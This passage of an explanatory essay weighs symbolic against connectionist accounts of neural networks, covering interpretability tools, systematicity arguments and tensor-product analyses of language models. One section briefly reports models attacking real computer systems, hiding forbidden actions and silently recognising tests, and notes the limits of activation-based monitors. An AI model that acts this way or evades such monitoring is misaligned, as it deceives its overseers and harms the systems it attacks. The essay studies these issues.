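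What the system does with a proposition also matters. A system might represent that banks often deny loans to members of a certain group because it believes this, is supposing it for the sake of argument, or has it as a goal. Chalmers therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which aims to find a system's attitudes to propositions as well as its concepts. The ideal result would be a log of the system's thoughts. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of success, and then the goal of making that move.

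A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only the most important attitudes, or only the active ones. An autoencoder takes only activations as input, so it could help identify active attitudes but not the lasting beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues were looking for.

Chalmers sees sparse autoencoders as a promising start, because they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers would still need a way to work out which concepts belong together. In 2024, Feng and colleagues did this for simple facts, such as "Greg lives in Italy," by finding the name and the country separately and then checking whether the model had bound them. Their work leaves open whether models do this with Smolensky's fillers and roles. The method works only for kinds of fact that the researchers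 chose in advance, and it cannot identify goals.

Symbolists should like the demand for propositions, but Chalmers does not share all of their assumptions. He thinks that a network could have beliefs and goals without a language of thought, and that several kinds of explanation can be useful at once. An account of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better, but an account of its beliefs and goals is easier to understand and explains why the system acted.

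### Is a partial reading good enough?

Two leading groups of interpretability researchers have stopped making a complete account their main goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said his team at Google DeepMind would judge its methods by whether they help with concrete safety problems. One of his examples was an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model noticed that someone was testing it, in which adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

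Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but now puts more emphasis on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. The team changed its priorities partly because complete accounts had proved difficult, and partly because people increasingly need to know what is going on inside models. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes is less likely to reveal that something is wrong. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

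Some of the new tools turn activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions can express whole propositions, so they are closer to Chalmers's log than a list of features is. Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

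However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two copies could come to use a phrase as a private code without making the reconstruction any worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by independent methods. Lindsey reported that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but said the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

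Reading a few units can also be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), units chosen for their apparent meanings usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such units also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

These successes all involve finding something, and proving that something is absent is much harder. If a monitor detects a plan to deceive and other methods confirm it, the finding holds even if most of the model is unexplained. But if the monitor detects nothing, a plan may still be in the error, in an unlabelled feature or in a combination that nobody checked. The case for partial interpretations is therefore strong when investigating why a model misbehaved, and much weaker when certifying that a model is safe.

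### Whose problem is the remainder?

A symbolist does not have to interpret every decimal place. An adding machine contains electrical noise, but we can ignore it because the digits come out the same without it. An autoencoder's error might be harmless in the same way. To show this, researchers would have to remove the error from every layer at once and find that the model behaved as before. If its behaviour changed, as Bushnaq's estimates suggest it would have in 2024, then some steps of the computation are in the uninterpreted error. Even with no error, a symbolist would still ask what the unlabelled features mean and how the labelled ones combine into propositions.

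Many connectionists expected a remainder, because they never thought that a list of meanings would give an exact account of a network. Smolensky had predicted that the parts of a network would have finer meanings than ordinary concepts. One of Hu and colleagues' findings fits this view particularly well. They compared their atoms with the basic units of meaning in HowNet, a database of concepts compiled by experts. A few atoms matched a single unit, but representing a unit more often took several atoms from different layers.

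But connectionists who say that the remainder can never be eliminated also have to explain why better autoencoders have made the reconstruction error much smaller. A smaller error does not by itself mean a better interpretation, because a direction can help reconstruct the activations and be easy to distinguish from the others without representing anything we could name.

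## Does systematic behaviour support a symbolic explanation?

Interpreting the inside of a network is slow and leaves gaps, so it would help if we could tell from a system's behaviour alone that it works with symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought we could do this for people, and their argument compares two ways of learning a language.

Someone who memorises a phrase book can learn any part of it without the rest. They might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like this. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. (Unlike a systematic interpretation, systematicity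 is a pattern in what a thinker can do.)

### Four thoughts and sixteen minds

Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, considers a thinker who can have only four thoughts: John loves John, John loves Mary, Mary loves John, and Mary loves Mary. On one theory, each thought is a single symbol with no parts, like the suits in a pack of cards. On the other, the thinker builds all four thoughts from "John", "loves", "Mary" and one way of combining them.

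If the thoughts have no parts, a mind could have any selection of them. There are 2⁴ = 16 selections, and in eight of them the mind can think exactly one of "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If the thoughts share parts, only four selections are possible:

| What the mind lacks | What it can think |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All four thoughts |
| "Mary" | John loves John |
| "John" | Mary loves Mary |
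| "Loves", the way of combining, or both names | None of them |

On the symbolic theory, thoughts are built from parts, so a mind that can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The theory therefore rules out minds that can think only one of the two, and we never find such minds. A connectionist theory without these parts gives no reason for their absence.

Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the argument to inference. Without shared structure, a mind could conclude that John went to the store on hearing that he and one or three others went, but not on hearing that he and two others went. They also expected animals to be systematic. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can probably also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

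They used a related argument against Smolensky's idea that a word such as "coffee" has a family of similar meanings. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, and it is hard to say what kind of similarity would be enough. Similar logical behaviour is not enough, because "furrier than" behaves logically like "slower than", but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris.

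Some critics denied that thought is systematic, but McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, defended the claim that it is. There are exceptions. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand the idiom "kicked the bucket", and Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, cited evidence that children are not strongly systematic when they first learn a language. But the argument can survive exceptions. As Aizawa suggests, the challenge is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is, and a theory on which thoughts have no parts gives no reason to expect any systematicity.

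### Why a well-behaved network is not enough

Many connectionists responded by building networks that behaved systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already said that such networks would not answer their argument. A designer could add a node for "Mary loves John" to every network that has one for "John loves Mary". But nothing about networks in general requires this, so a connectionist must also explain "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds".

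Fodor and McLaughlin repeated the complaint about Smolensky's tensor products, in a passage that Hadley quotes. They argued that Smolensky could perhaps wire a network so that it can represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent "Mary loves John", but that he could equally well wire it so that it can represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*.

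In *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, a book review, Phillips (2007) compares the systematicity argument to asking people how much money they are carrying. If every amount is a multiple of five cents, you infer that the smallest coin is worth five cents. A theory with one-cent coins is compatible with these amounts, but it doesn't explain why nobody has 12 cents.

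Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much. As Russin and colleagues explain his point, everyone agrees that a network can implement a symbolic machine. If the basic features of networks prevented systematicity, they would prevent it in those networks too. This refutes the claim that no network can be systematic. It does not answer the complaint about explanation, because a symbolist can say that the symbols explain why those networks are systematic.

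### A symbolic program with a gap

Symbolists have trouble meeting their own demand. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, point out that a grammar can be fully symbolic and still be unsystematic. Here are two simple grammars that show the difference:

| Rules for sentences | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Any name + "loves" + any name | John loves John, John loves Mary, Mary loves John, Mary loves Mary |
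| "John loves" + any name; any name + "loves Mary" | John loves John, John loves Mary, Mary loves Mary |

The second grammar uses the same words with the same meanings, and each name can stand for either the lover or the loved. We can interpret all its sentences systematically, yet it cannot produce "Mary loves John". The table of four possible minds left out this case because it was based on the assumption that there is a single way of combining words, which accepts any name in either position.

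Aizawa concluded in his book that neither side explains systematicity, because both need an assumption made only to fit the facts. According to Phillips, the book uses Earth-centred astronomy as its example of a bad explanation. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, so astronomers added extra circles to the planets' orbits. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, the backward motion followed from the movements of the Earth and the planets, with no extra circles needed to produce it. By this standard, a symbolist who adds that the mind's grammar happens to be of the first kind is also making an assumption only to fit the facts.

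Symbolists reply that the right kind of grammar was part of their hypothesis from the start. *Analogy, Cognitive Architecture and Universal Construction* answers that they still have not named a principle that guarantees such grammars. Smolensky similarly accused symbolists in 1994 of getting systematicity by assuming it.

Hadley thought this was unfair to the symbolists, who had at least indicated what kind of operations could produce systematicity. But Hadley also argued that symbols have no effect without these background operations, so connectionists may likewise assume suitable weights, and both sides could explain systematicity. Aizawa (2003) accepted the symmetry but concluded that neither side could, on the grounds that an arbitrary assumption does not explain a result just because the result follows from it.

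Phillips and Wilson looked for a better explanation in category theory. The product of a set of lovers and a set of loved ones contains every pair, so with two names in each set it has four members. The second grammar gives only three of these pairs, so they do not form a product. Phillips and Wilson argue that if the mind uses constructions of this general kind, the systematic set of abilities is the only one it can have. This removes the choice between grammars, though it leaves open why minds use these constructions.

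The symbolists do have one modest advantage. If we count one rule for each name, the first grammar has three rules and the second has four, because the gap requires an extra rule. A learner that prefers short grammars would therefore tend to become systematic. But this explanation depends largely on the learner's preference, and a network might acquire a similar preference through training.

### A network trained to generalise

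The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested a way to detect such a preference from behaviour. His example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. One speaker has learned the 20 words and how to combine them, and another has learned 100 separate sentences. Both know the same sentences, so to tell them apart we teach them a new name in a single sentence. Only the first speaker can use it with the other nine predicates. Russin and colleagues note that machine learning researchers now use very similar tests.

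Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a test of this kind to 25 people and a transformer. Each instruction in the test's invented language stood for a row of coloured circles. For example, if "wif" means a red circle, "zup" a yellow one, and "wif fep" three red ones, then "zup fep" should mean three yellow ones. The participants studied 14 examples and then responded to ten new instructions.

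The network had been trained on many small problems, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each problem, it received a set of examples and a new instruction, and training adjusted its weights to improve its answer. This is called meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn from examples. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could get the meanings of the words only from the examples it was given.

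| Result | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Right when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one circle for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

These figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers sampled from the network's probabilities. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it got every instruction right.

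The close match in accuracy is less remarkable because Lake and Baroni deliberately included typical human errors in the training, at about the rate people made them. Their comparison with other models is more informative. They scored each model by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to people's answers, so a score closer to zero is better. The network scored −358.1, and a symbolic program that knew the correct grammar and sometimes made typical human errors scored −357.2. Lake and Baroni treated this as a tie, so the behaviour could not show whether people were using symbolic rules.

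In a second test, 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. The network did much better, scoring −693.1 against the symbolic program's −1,008.5. But the network could adapt to any pattern in people's answers, while the symbolic program had only three built-in biases. A more flexible symbolic program might have done better.

When Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of network only to copy answers from the examples, it scored −1,586.4 on the first test. So the architecture allows both systematic and unsystematic networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said. Practice on problems that rewarded systematic answers made the difference. This is the kind of mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, and it would explain human systematicity if people had a similar history of practice. Lake and Baroni did not try to show that people had such a history, since they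 were modelling adults' skills and not how adults acquire them.

### The dispute over the test

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argued that the network had not achieved human-like systematicity, partly because the test problems were not very new. If we ignore which words and colours stood for what, 179 of the 200 validation problems used a combination of rules that had already appeared among the 100,000 training problems. The network might have memorised these combinations and learned only to fill in the right words.

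Second, when they ran the trained network again with ten attempts at each instruction, its success rate was only 41% on the worst problem, and 52% and 54% on the next two. On the worst problem, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only example containing the word for "twice" showed a colour followed by "thrice twice", with six circles as the answer. If both words meant "thrice", the answer would have been nine circles, so a careful reasoner could have ruled out that reading.

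These failures count against the network's reliability, but they are weaker evidence about whether it is human-like. Woydt and colleagues chose the problems on which the network did worst, and nobody had tested people on them. People also got about a fifth of the instructions wrong on the problem they did see. By Woydt and colleagues' definition, someone who consistently applies a misunderstood rule is making a systematic error. Their better evidence comes from another problem, in which the network handled one instruction differently from others with the same structure.

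The point about repeated combinations is stronger, because the repetition could explain the network's successes without systematicity. But Lake and Baroni reported that the network could also infer some rules absent from its training, which memorised combinations would not explain. Both sides could make progress with test problems that differ more from the training problems.

Woydt and colleagues retested this small 2023 network, so we cannot infer from their results what large language models can do. Those models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training, for example by writing a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that even for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it produced had a structure that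 matched no sentence in its training data. They also describe less systematic behaviour, such as models responding unsafely to a dangerous request when its capitalisation or spelling is changed. But people are not perfectly systematic either. For example, both people and language models judge the validity of an argument less well when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

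### What networks do to the old evidence

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the traditional evidence no longer supports a symbolic account of how people think. To see why using Bayes' rule, suppose we start with even odds that people think with symbols. If systematic behaviour is 20 times as probable with symbols as without them, observing it raises the odds to 20 to 1. If we then learn that networks without built-in symbols often behave the same way, and revise the ratio to 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1.

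Networks could also produce this behaviour because training has built a symbolic system inside them. Griffiths and colleagues accept this possibility, so they do not claim to have refuted symbolic accounts. They say that symbolists now need either new kinds of evidence about people or a better understanding of how networks produce systematic behaviour. (Some researchers have looked for symbolic structure in the activations themselves.)

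More detailed behavioural evidence could also help answer this question. People learn some rules better when the examples come in blocks of the same type than when the types are mixed. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a meta-learning network showed the same advantage on a task with combinations of colours and animals. A symbolic program that learned equally well in any order could match people's final answers but would not reproduce the advantage of blocks.

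Griffiths and colleagues still give symbols an important role at Marr's computational level, which describes the problem that a system solves. Language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, and a network that learns to predict them has to approximate their rules. We can therefore use grammar to explain why a model's sentences are well formed, without claiming that the model uses a grammar to produce them. Similarly, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, though it doesn't describe their muscles and feathers.

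This is a sensible division of labour, but it gives Fodor and Pylyshyn less than they wanted, since their claim was about the representations and processes in the mind. They could also object that it explains the systematicity of networks by that of the text people wrote. We would then need another explanation for people, who learn from perhaps 10 to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Animals are even harder to explain this way because, if they are systematic, they did not learn to be so from sentences. A connectionist can answer that the physical world also provides practice, since an animal sees large things beside small ones in every arrangement.

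### Do written steps show the reasoning?

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A symbolist might hope that these are the meaningful steps that were hard to find among the hidden units. *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the meaning of these steps matters.

They trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a written trace of a search for the exit, and a correct path. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising square it has found. It gives each square a score:

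score = steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining

A square that is three steps from the start and an estimated four from the exit scores 7, so the algorithm explores it before a square that scores 9. Every line of a trace therefore has an exact meaning, and a program can check it against the maze.

The models trained on correct traces solved many more mazes than models trained on paths alone, which seems to suggest that they had learned to search. But they sometimes reached a correct path after writing an invalid trace. Stechly and colleagues then trained other models on mazes paired with their correct paths but with traces from different mazes. These models performed about as well as those trained on matching traces, and did better in some tests on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

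If we read a mismatched trace as reasoning, it contains false claims about the maze. For example, it may include a wall among the squares to explore. The correct path does not follow from these claims, so the meanings we give to the steps, like the labels on a network's nodes, cannot explain how the model found it. The reading therefore fails the symbolist standard even when the final answer is right.

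The experiment does not rule out that the written steps had an effect. Writing a trace gives a transformer more computation before it outputs a path, and the model might use the trace in a way unrelated to its ordinary meaning. The experiment also does not rule out that the model represented the maze internally, since a model could search the maze properly in its activations while writing nonsense.

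We should also be careful about applying the result to large language models. The maze models were trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle, and some learned from traces that the researchers had deliberately mismatched. A model that has learned from human explanations may rely much more on the content of its steps. If it writes that a train leaves at 3:00 and later uses this time to calculate when the train arrives, the calculation may well depend on the written step, as it appears to.

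The maze result won't surprise many connectionists, because they never expected a network's useful computation to be written out in readable steps. It is also compatible with symbolism, which is a theory about the internal states that cause behaviour, not about everything a system writes down. But a symbolist who wants to count a model's written steps as its reasoning has to show that the model uses them to reach its answer. If we changed the departure time to 4:00, for example, the arrival time should also move by an hour.

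## Does a symbolic formula that fits the activations explain them?

A symbolist who can't rely on what a model writes down can look for symbols in its activations. Smolensky showed how a network could store a sentence by using tensor products to bind fillers to roles, but he didn't show that any network learns to do this. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks do by trying to reproduce the activations of ordinary trained networks with Smolensky's formula in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Smolensky is one of the study's four authors.

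### Fitting the formula

They call their method DISCOVER, and introduce it with a network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that QMZ becomes ZMQ. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the list and produces 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, receives only those numbers and writes out the reversed list, so the numbers must contain both the letters and their order. The method has five steps:

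1. Guess the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be "first", "second" and so on.
2. Give each filler and each role a vector, and combine them with the formula below.
3. Adjust the vectors, W and b until the formula's results are as close as possible to the encoder's. The network itself does not change.
4. Use the formula to calculate encodings for new lists, and give these to the decoder in place of the real ones.
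5. Count how often the decoder still writes the whole answer correctly.

encoding = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

W is a table of weights that mixes the numbers, and b is a constant. The formula includes them because a network can have an orderly code that nobody could read from its individual units. Suppose A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, and a network stores a pair of letters x and y as x + y and x − y. It stores CA as (4, 2) and AC as (4, −2). Neither number stands for a letter, but half their sum gives the first letter and half their difference gives the second.

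The formula could easily have failed. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the encodings of any such lists must satisfy

QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

because Q and S cancel out, leaving V, M and Z in their places. Nothing about the design of these networks forces them to obey equations like this.

McCoy and colleagues tried five sets of roles. Here is what each assigns to the list QMZC:

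| Roles | Q | M | Z | C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| From the right | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | 6 |
| Two-way | 1st and 4th | 2nd and 3rd | 3rd and 2nd | 4th and 1st | 21 |
| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

They trained ten copies of the reversing network, and all ten got every test list right. With two-way roles, the decoder was still right at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Roles based on positions from the right did nearly as well, but those based on positions from the left did badly, which makes sense because the last letter of the input comes first in the output.

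The result held for several kinds of network. McCoy and colleagues trained four architectures to copy, reverse or interleave lists, and two-way roles worked well in all 12 combinations of architecture and task. The lowest average was 97.3%, and the other 11 were above 99%. The bag-of-words formula, which records the letters but not their order, did badly every time.

Having more adjustable numbers does not explain why some formulas fit better, though a formula with enough of them might fit almost anything. The 729 neighbour roles did worse than the 21 two-way roles in every combination. This comparison is slightly unfair, because neighbours do not always identify a list. For example, AABAAA and AAABAA contain exactly the same pairs of letters and neighbours. Comparing positions from the left with positions from the right is fairer, because there are six of each and both identify every list.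 These two often gave very different results.

### From letters to language models

A language model produces a vector for every token in every layer, so it is less obvious where to look for the representation of a whole sentence. In the models that McCoy and colleagues studied, a token's vector can include information about earlier tokens but not later ones. The full stop is therefore the first token whose vector could represent the complete sentence.

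They tested this on seven models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. They trained a separate network, the reader, to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector alone. The reader recovered every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet". It typically recovered over 85% of lists of three to five nouns, and over half of a set of more complicated sentences, word for word. When they gave the reader vectors calculated from the formula instead, it still recovered every simple sentence and did about as well on the lists as it had with the real vectors.

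For the complicated sentences, two-way positions fitted better than grammatical roles, even when the reader's task was to produce a grammatical analysis. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order, rather than the grammatical tree a symbolist might have expected.

Since the reader was a new network, these tests could not show whether the language models themselves use this structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore had one model, GPT-OSS, perform six tasks using the formula's vectors: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a short Python program returns, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the model's vectors for the whole problem with the formula's in all 25 layers, leaving only those for the fixed instructions unchanged.

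The best roles were specific to each task, such as "second letter in the list x" or "adjective describing the object". They were also based on the assumption that each token's vector stores both that token and the earlier ones. With these roles, accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own, and the largest gap was in arithmetic.

However, this test counts correct answers without checking whether they match the model's original answers. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right, and two systems can both score 76% while getting different syllogisms wrong. The formula may therefore preserve the model's ability without reproducing its mistakes, and a faithful explanation would have to account for both.

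### Moving "clever"

If a network's vectors really are sums of fillers bound to roles, we should be able to replace one term and leave the rest alone:

vector for QMZ − (Z as third) + (U as third) = vector for QMU

This edit changes every number in the vector by a precise amount, so it doesn't depend on any unit standing for Z. The edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks.

In a sentence, we can also keep the word and change its role. Suppose GPT-OSS has read "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". We subtract "clever" as an adjective describing the subject and add "clever" as an adjective describing the object. The model should then behave as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with an average success rate of 90.3%. These are some of them:

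| What the edit does | Success |
|---|---|
| Replaces one number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swaps two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Changes which function a program calls | 95% |
| Moves a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Moves an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Moves a clause beginning with "who" | 95.8% |
| Moves a phrase such as "near the gardener" | 89.2% |

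The edits to a calculation had the right arithmetical effect. For instance, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34.

When McCoy and colleagues edited only a word's own vectors, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but moving it worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in one place and the sentence's structure across many tokens.

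They also checked whether these edits merely changed a word's place in the line. Consider two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, we can move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, so that it describes the librarian. But the librarian is the object in the first sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the second. If the model stored only word positions, either edit would work on either sentence. Instead, each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. The separation was weaker for some other structures. In the worst case, edits meant for the other sentence worked 39% and 61% of the time, so word order also seems to play some part.

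### Combinations the formula has not seen

All these results are compatible with a less interesting code, in which the network has one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", and adds up whichever vectors apply. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this kind of code, using the example of units labelled "Mary-subject" and "Mary-object".

To distinguish the two codes, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain combinations and then tested it on them. For example, they could leave out every sentence with "scientist" as the subject. The formula can predict the missing combination from the others if the network uses the same vector for "scientist" in every role, but not if the network's codes are unrelated. In that case, the best strategy is to place the familiar items correctly and guess the order of the rest. With n new combinations, the guess has a 1 in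 n! chance of being right, which is 1 in 2 for two combinations and 1 in 6 for three.

They first tried this on two networks whose codes they had designed. One used tensor products, and the other had a random vector for each combination. The formula matched both networks well on the combinations used to fit it. On new combinations, it succeeded with the first network and failed completely with the second. A good fit on the original combinations is therefore not enough to show that a network has fillers and roles.

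Most of the trained networks passed. The formula did much better than guessing for all seven language models and for all the letter networks except the interleaving Transformer. For GPT-OSS, these are the scores with two new combinations, on the examples used to tune the test:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Code and the three grammar tasks | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% |
| Arithmetic | 43% |
| Guessing | 50% |

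In arithmetic, a formula fitted the activations closely but gave no evidence that each number has the same vector in every position. McCoy and colleagues suggest that noise may cause failures like this, but a separate code for each number in each position would also explain this one.

The formula's success on the language models' full stops depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary. In three models, accuracy with five new combinations was zero without the penalty and 86 to 90% with it. The penalty contains no information about the new combinations. It only favours vectors that several combinations could share.

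A more serious limitation of this test is that the network had already been trained on the combinations that were new to the formula. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Training may give a network an orderly code for the combinations in its training data but no suitable code for others. The test therefore supports a claim about how networks store familiar combinations, but it provides little evidence about whether they can represent new ones, which was the question about systematicity.

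### What a list of features misses

The sparse autoencoders discussed earlier also represent an activation vector as a sum, but their terms are separate features. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that if 2, 1 and 7 are three features, the lists 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum, so the sum doesn't distinguish them.

We can fix this with a separate feature for each item in each position. Zhang and McCoy studied sentences with 77 possible subjects, the same 77 possible objects and five verbs, which would need 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 features. But this list would not show that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" both involve an actor. Splitting each feature into a filler and a role makes the connection explicit, and takes only 82 fillers and three roles. The difference grows with the vocabulary. For 50,000 words in 100 positions,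 we would need five million separate features, but only 50,100 vectors for fillers and roles.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies the same idea to a network that plays the board game Othello. The 64 squares are the roles, and the fillers are "empty", "current player" and "opponent". Unbinding recovers the contents of each square from the network's activations, so the activations contain this information, but it could be a small part of them. DISCOVER makes a stronger claim because it tries to reconstruct the whole vector.

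Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to connect four methods that researchers usually apply separately. They fitted it to each model, then used the fitted formula to calculate substitutes for the usual tools. One such tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to identify, say, a sentence's subject from the activations. Unbinding does the same job without further training. On one model's sentence vectors, the calculated probe identified the subject 100% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a trained probe. On another model's vectors, it was correct 90% of the time, compared with 99% for a trained probe.

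A second tool, activation patching, copies an activation from one prompt into another to see how the output changes. Instead of copying the activation, Zhang and McCoy inserted the one the formula predicted. The two methods had almost identical effects on three language models, with correlations of at least 0.9998.

These are impressive results for one formula, but most of them do not depend on fillers and roles. Analogies and patching would work equally well if each vector were a sum of unrelated features, because exchanging "actor as subject" for "linguist as subject" would still change the sum by the same amount in every sentence. The formula also had room for unrelated codes, since it gave each of only 82 fillers at least 128 numbers. Evidence that the vectors share parts has to come from tests on new combinations, and Zhang and McCoy report an initial success on one such test.

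### What the formula leaves unexplained

DISCOVER cannot find roles that the experimenter has not thought of. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, and the best formula for one architecture was right only 87% of the time. The network may have had only a rough version of the structure, or they may have guessed the wrong roles. The method cannot tell these apart. (An earlier version learned the roles for itself, but they wanted to test the form of the code without also having to discover its content.)

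A formula can also make distinctions that the code it fits does not. If a network counts positions only from the left, two-way roles will still fit it perfectly, because the formula can ignore the position from the right. To find out what the network distinguishes, researchers would have to simplify the formula until it no longer fit. McCoy and colleagues did not try this. They wanted to show that some formula of this family fits, and the family is broad enough to include most other well-known schemes for combining symbols in vectors.

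Finally, the method describes representations but does not explain how the network produces or uses them. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a complete feather rather than how it grows. They do not claim that networks calculate tensor products.

For a symbolist, this last gap is the most important. The symbolist standard has a condition on parts and wholes and another on steps, and DISCOVER addresses only the first. In the earlier example, the formula describes how the model stores the question −2 + 3 × −4. It adds a separate contribution for each number, so it has no term for the product, −12. GPT-OSS can answer correctly from the formula's vectors, so it must do the multiplication afterwards, in steps that the formula does not cover.

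### Is this just implementation?

Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that a network could behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. McCoy and colleagues deny that the new results prove this. They also reject the opposite view, that the success of networks lets us eliminate symbols from theories of thought. They defend Smolensky's position, which they call limitivism, that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but are only approximately symbolic in practice.

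Their first piece of evidence is that the edits to GPT-OSS worked 90.3% of the time, whereas a true symbol system should respond correctly every time. But an edit may also fail because the formula is slightly wrong. The experimenters chose the roles and assumed they were the same in every layer, while admitting that this was probably false. The 9.7% failure rate therefore combines the network's departures from symbolic structure with errors in the experimenters' description of it, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

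The second, more surprising piece of evidence is that, on complicated sentences, the reader did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones, although it had been trained only on the real ones. It recovered 96% from the formula's vectors and 71% from the real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer. McCoy and colleagues argue that the real vectors contain an imperfect version of the symbolic structure, and that the reader learned to rely on this structure and so did better when the formula supplied a clean copy.

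This plausibly explains why the reader improved. It also means that the formula and the real vectors led to different results for at least a quarter of the sentences, so the formula does not capture everything in those vectors. Information that acts as noise for the reader may be useful to GPT-OSS. A language model has to predict the next word as well as retain information about the last sentence, and the full stop's vector may serve both purposes.

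A symbolist can also object that imprecise activations do not make a system only approximately symbolic, any more than electrical noise does in an adding machine. Departures from the formula matter only if they affect the results. In GPT-OSS's six tasks, removing them lowered accuracy by at most 2.36 points. In one of Zhang and McCoy's list-reversing networks, the formula missed 17% of the variation in the activations, but every answer was still correct.

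These cases favour implementation more than McCoy and colleagues allow, at least for how networks store simple problems. But they all come from tasks that a short symbolic program could do perfectly, which leaves little for anything else to contribute. McCoy and colleagues suspect that departures from the formula help models with the less orderly parts of language. In the three language models Zhang and McCoy studied, the formula did not account for 26% to 36% of the variation in the full stop's vector, even for simple sentences. We don't yet know how much of that variation the models use.

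### What would move each side

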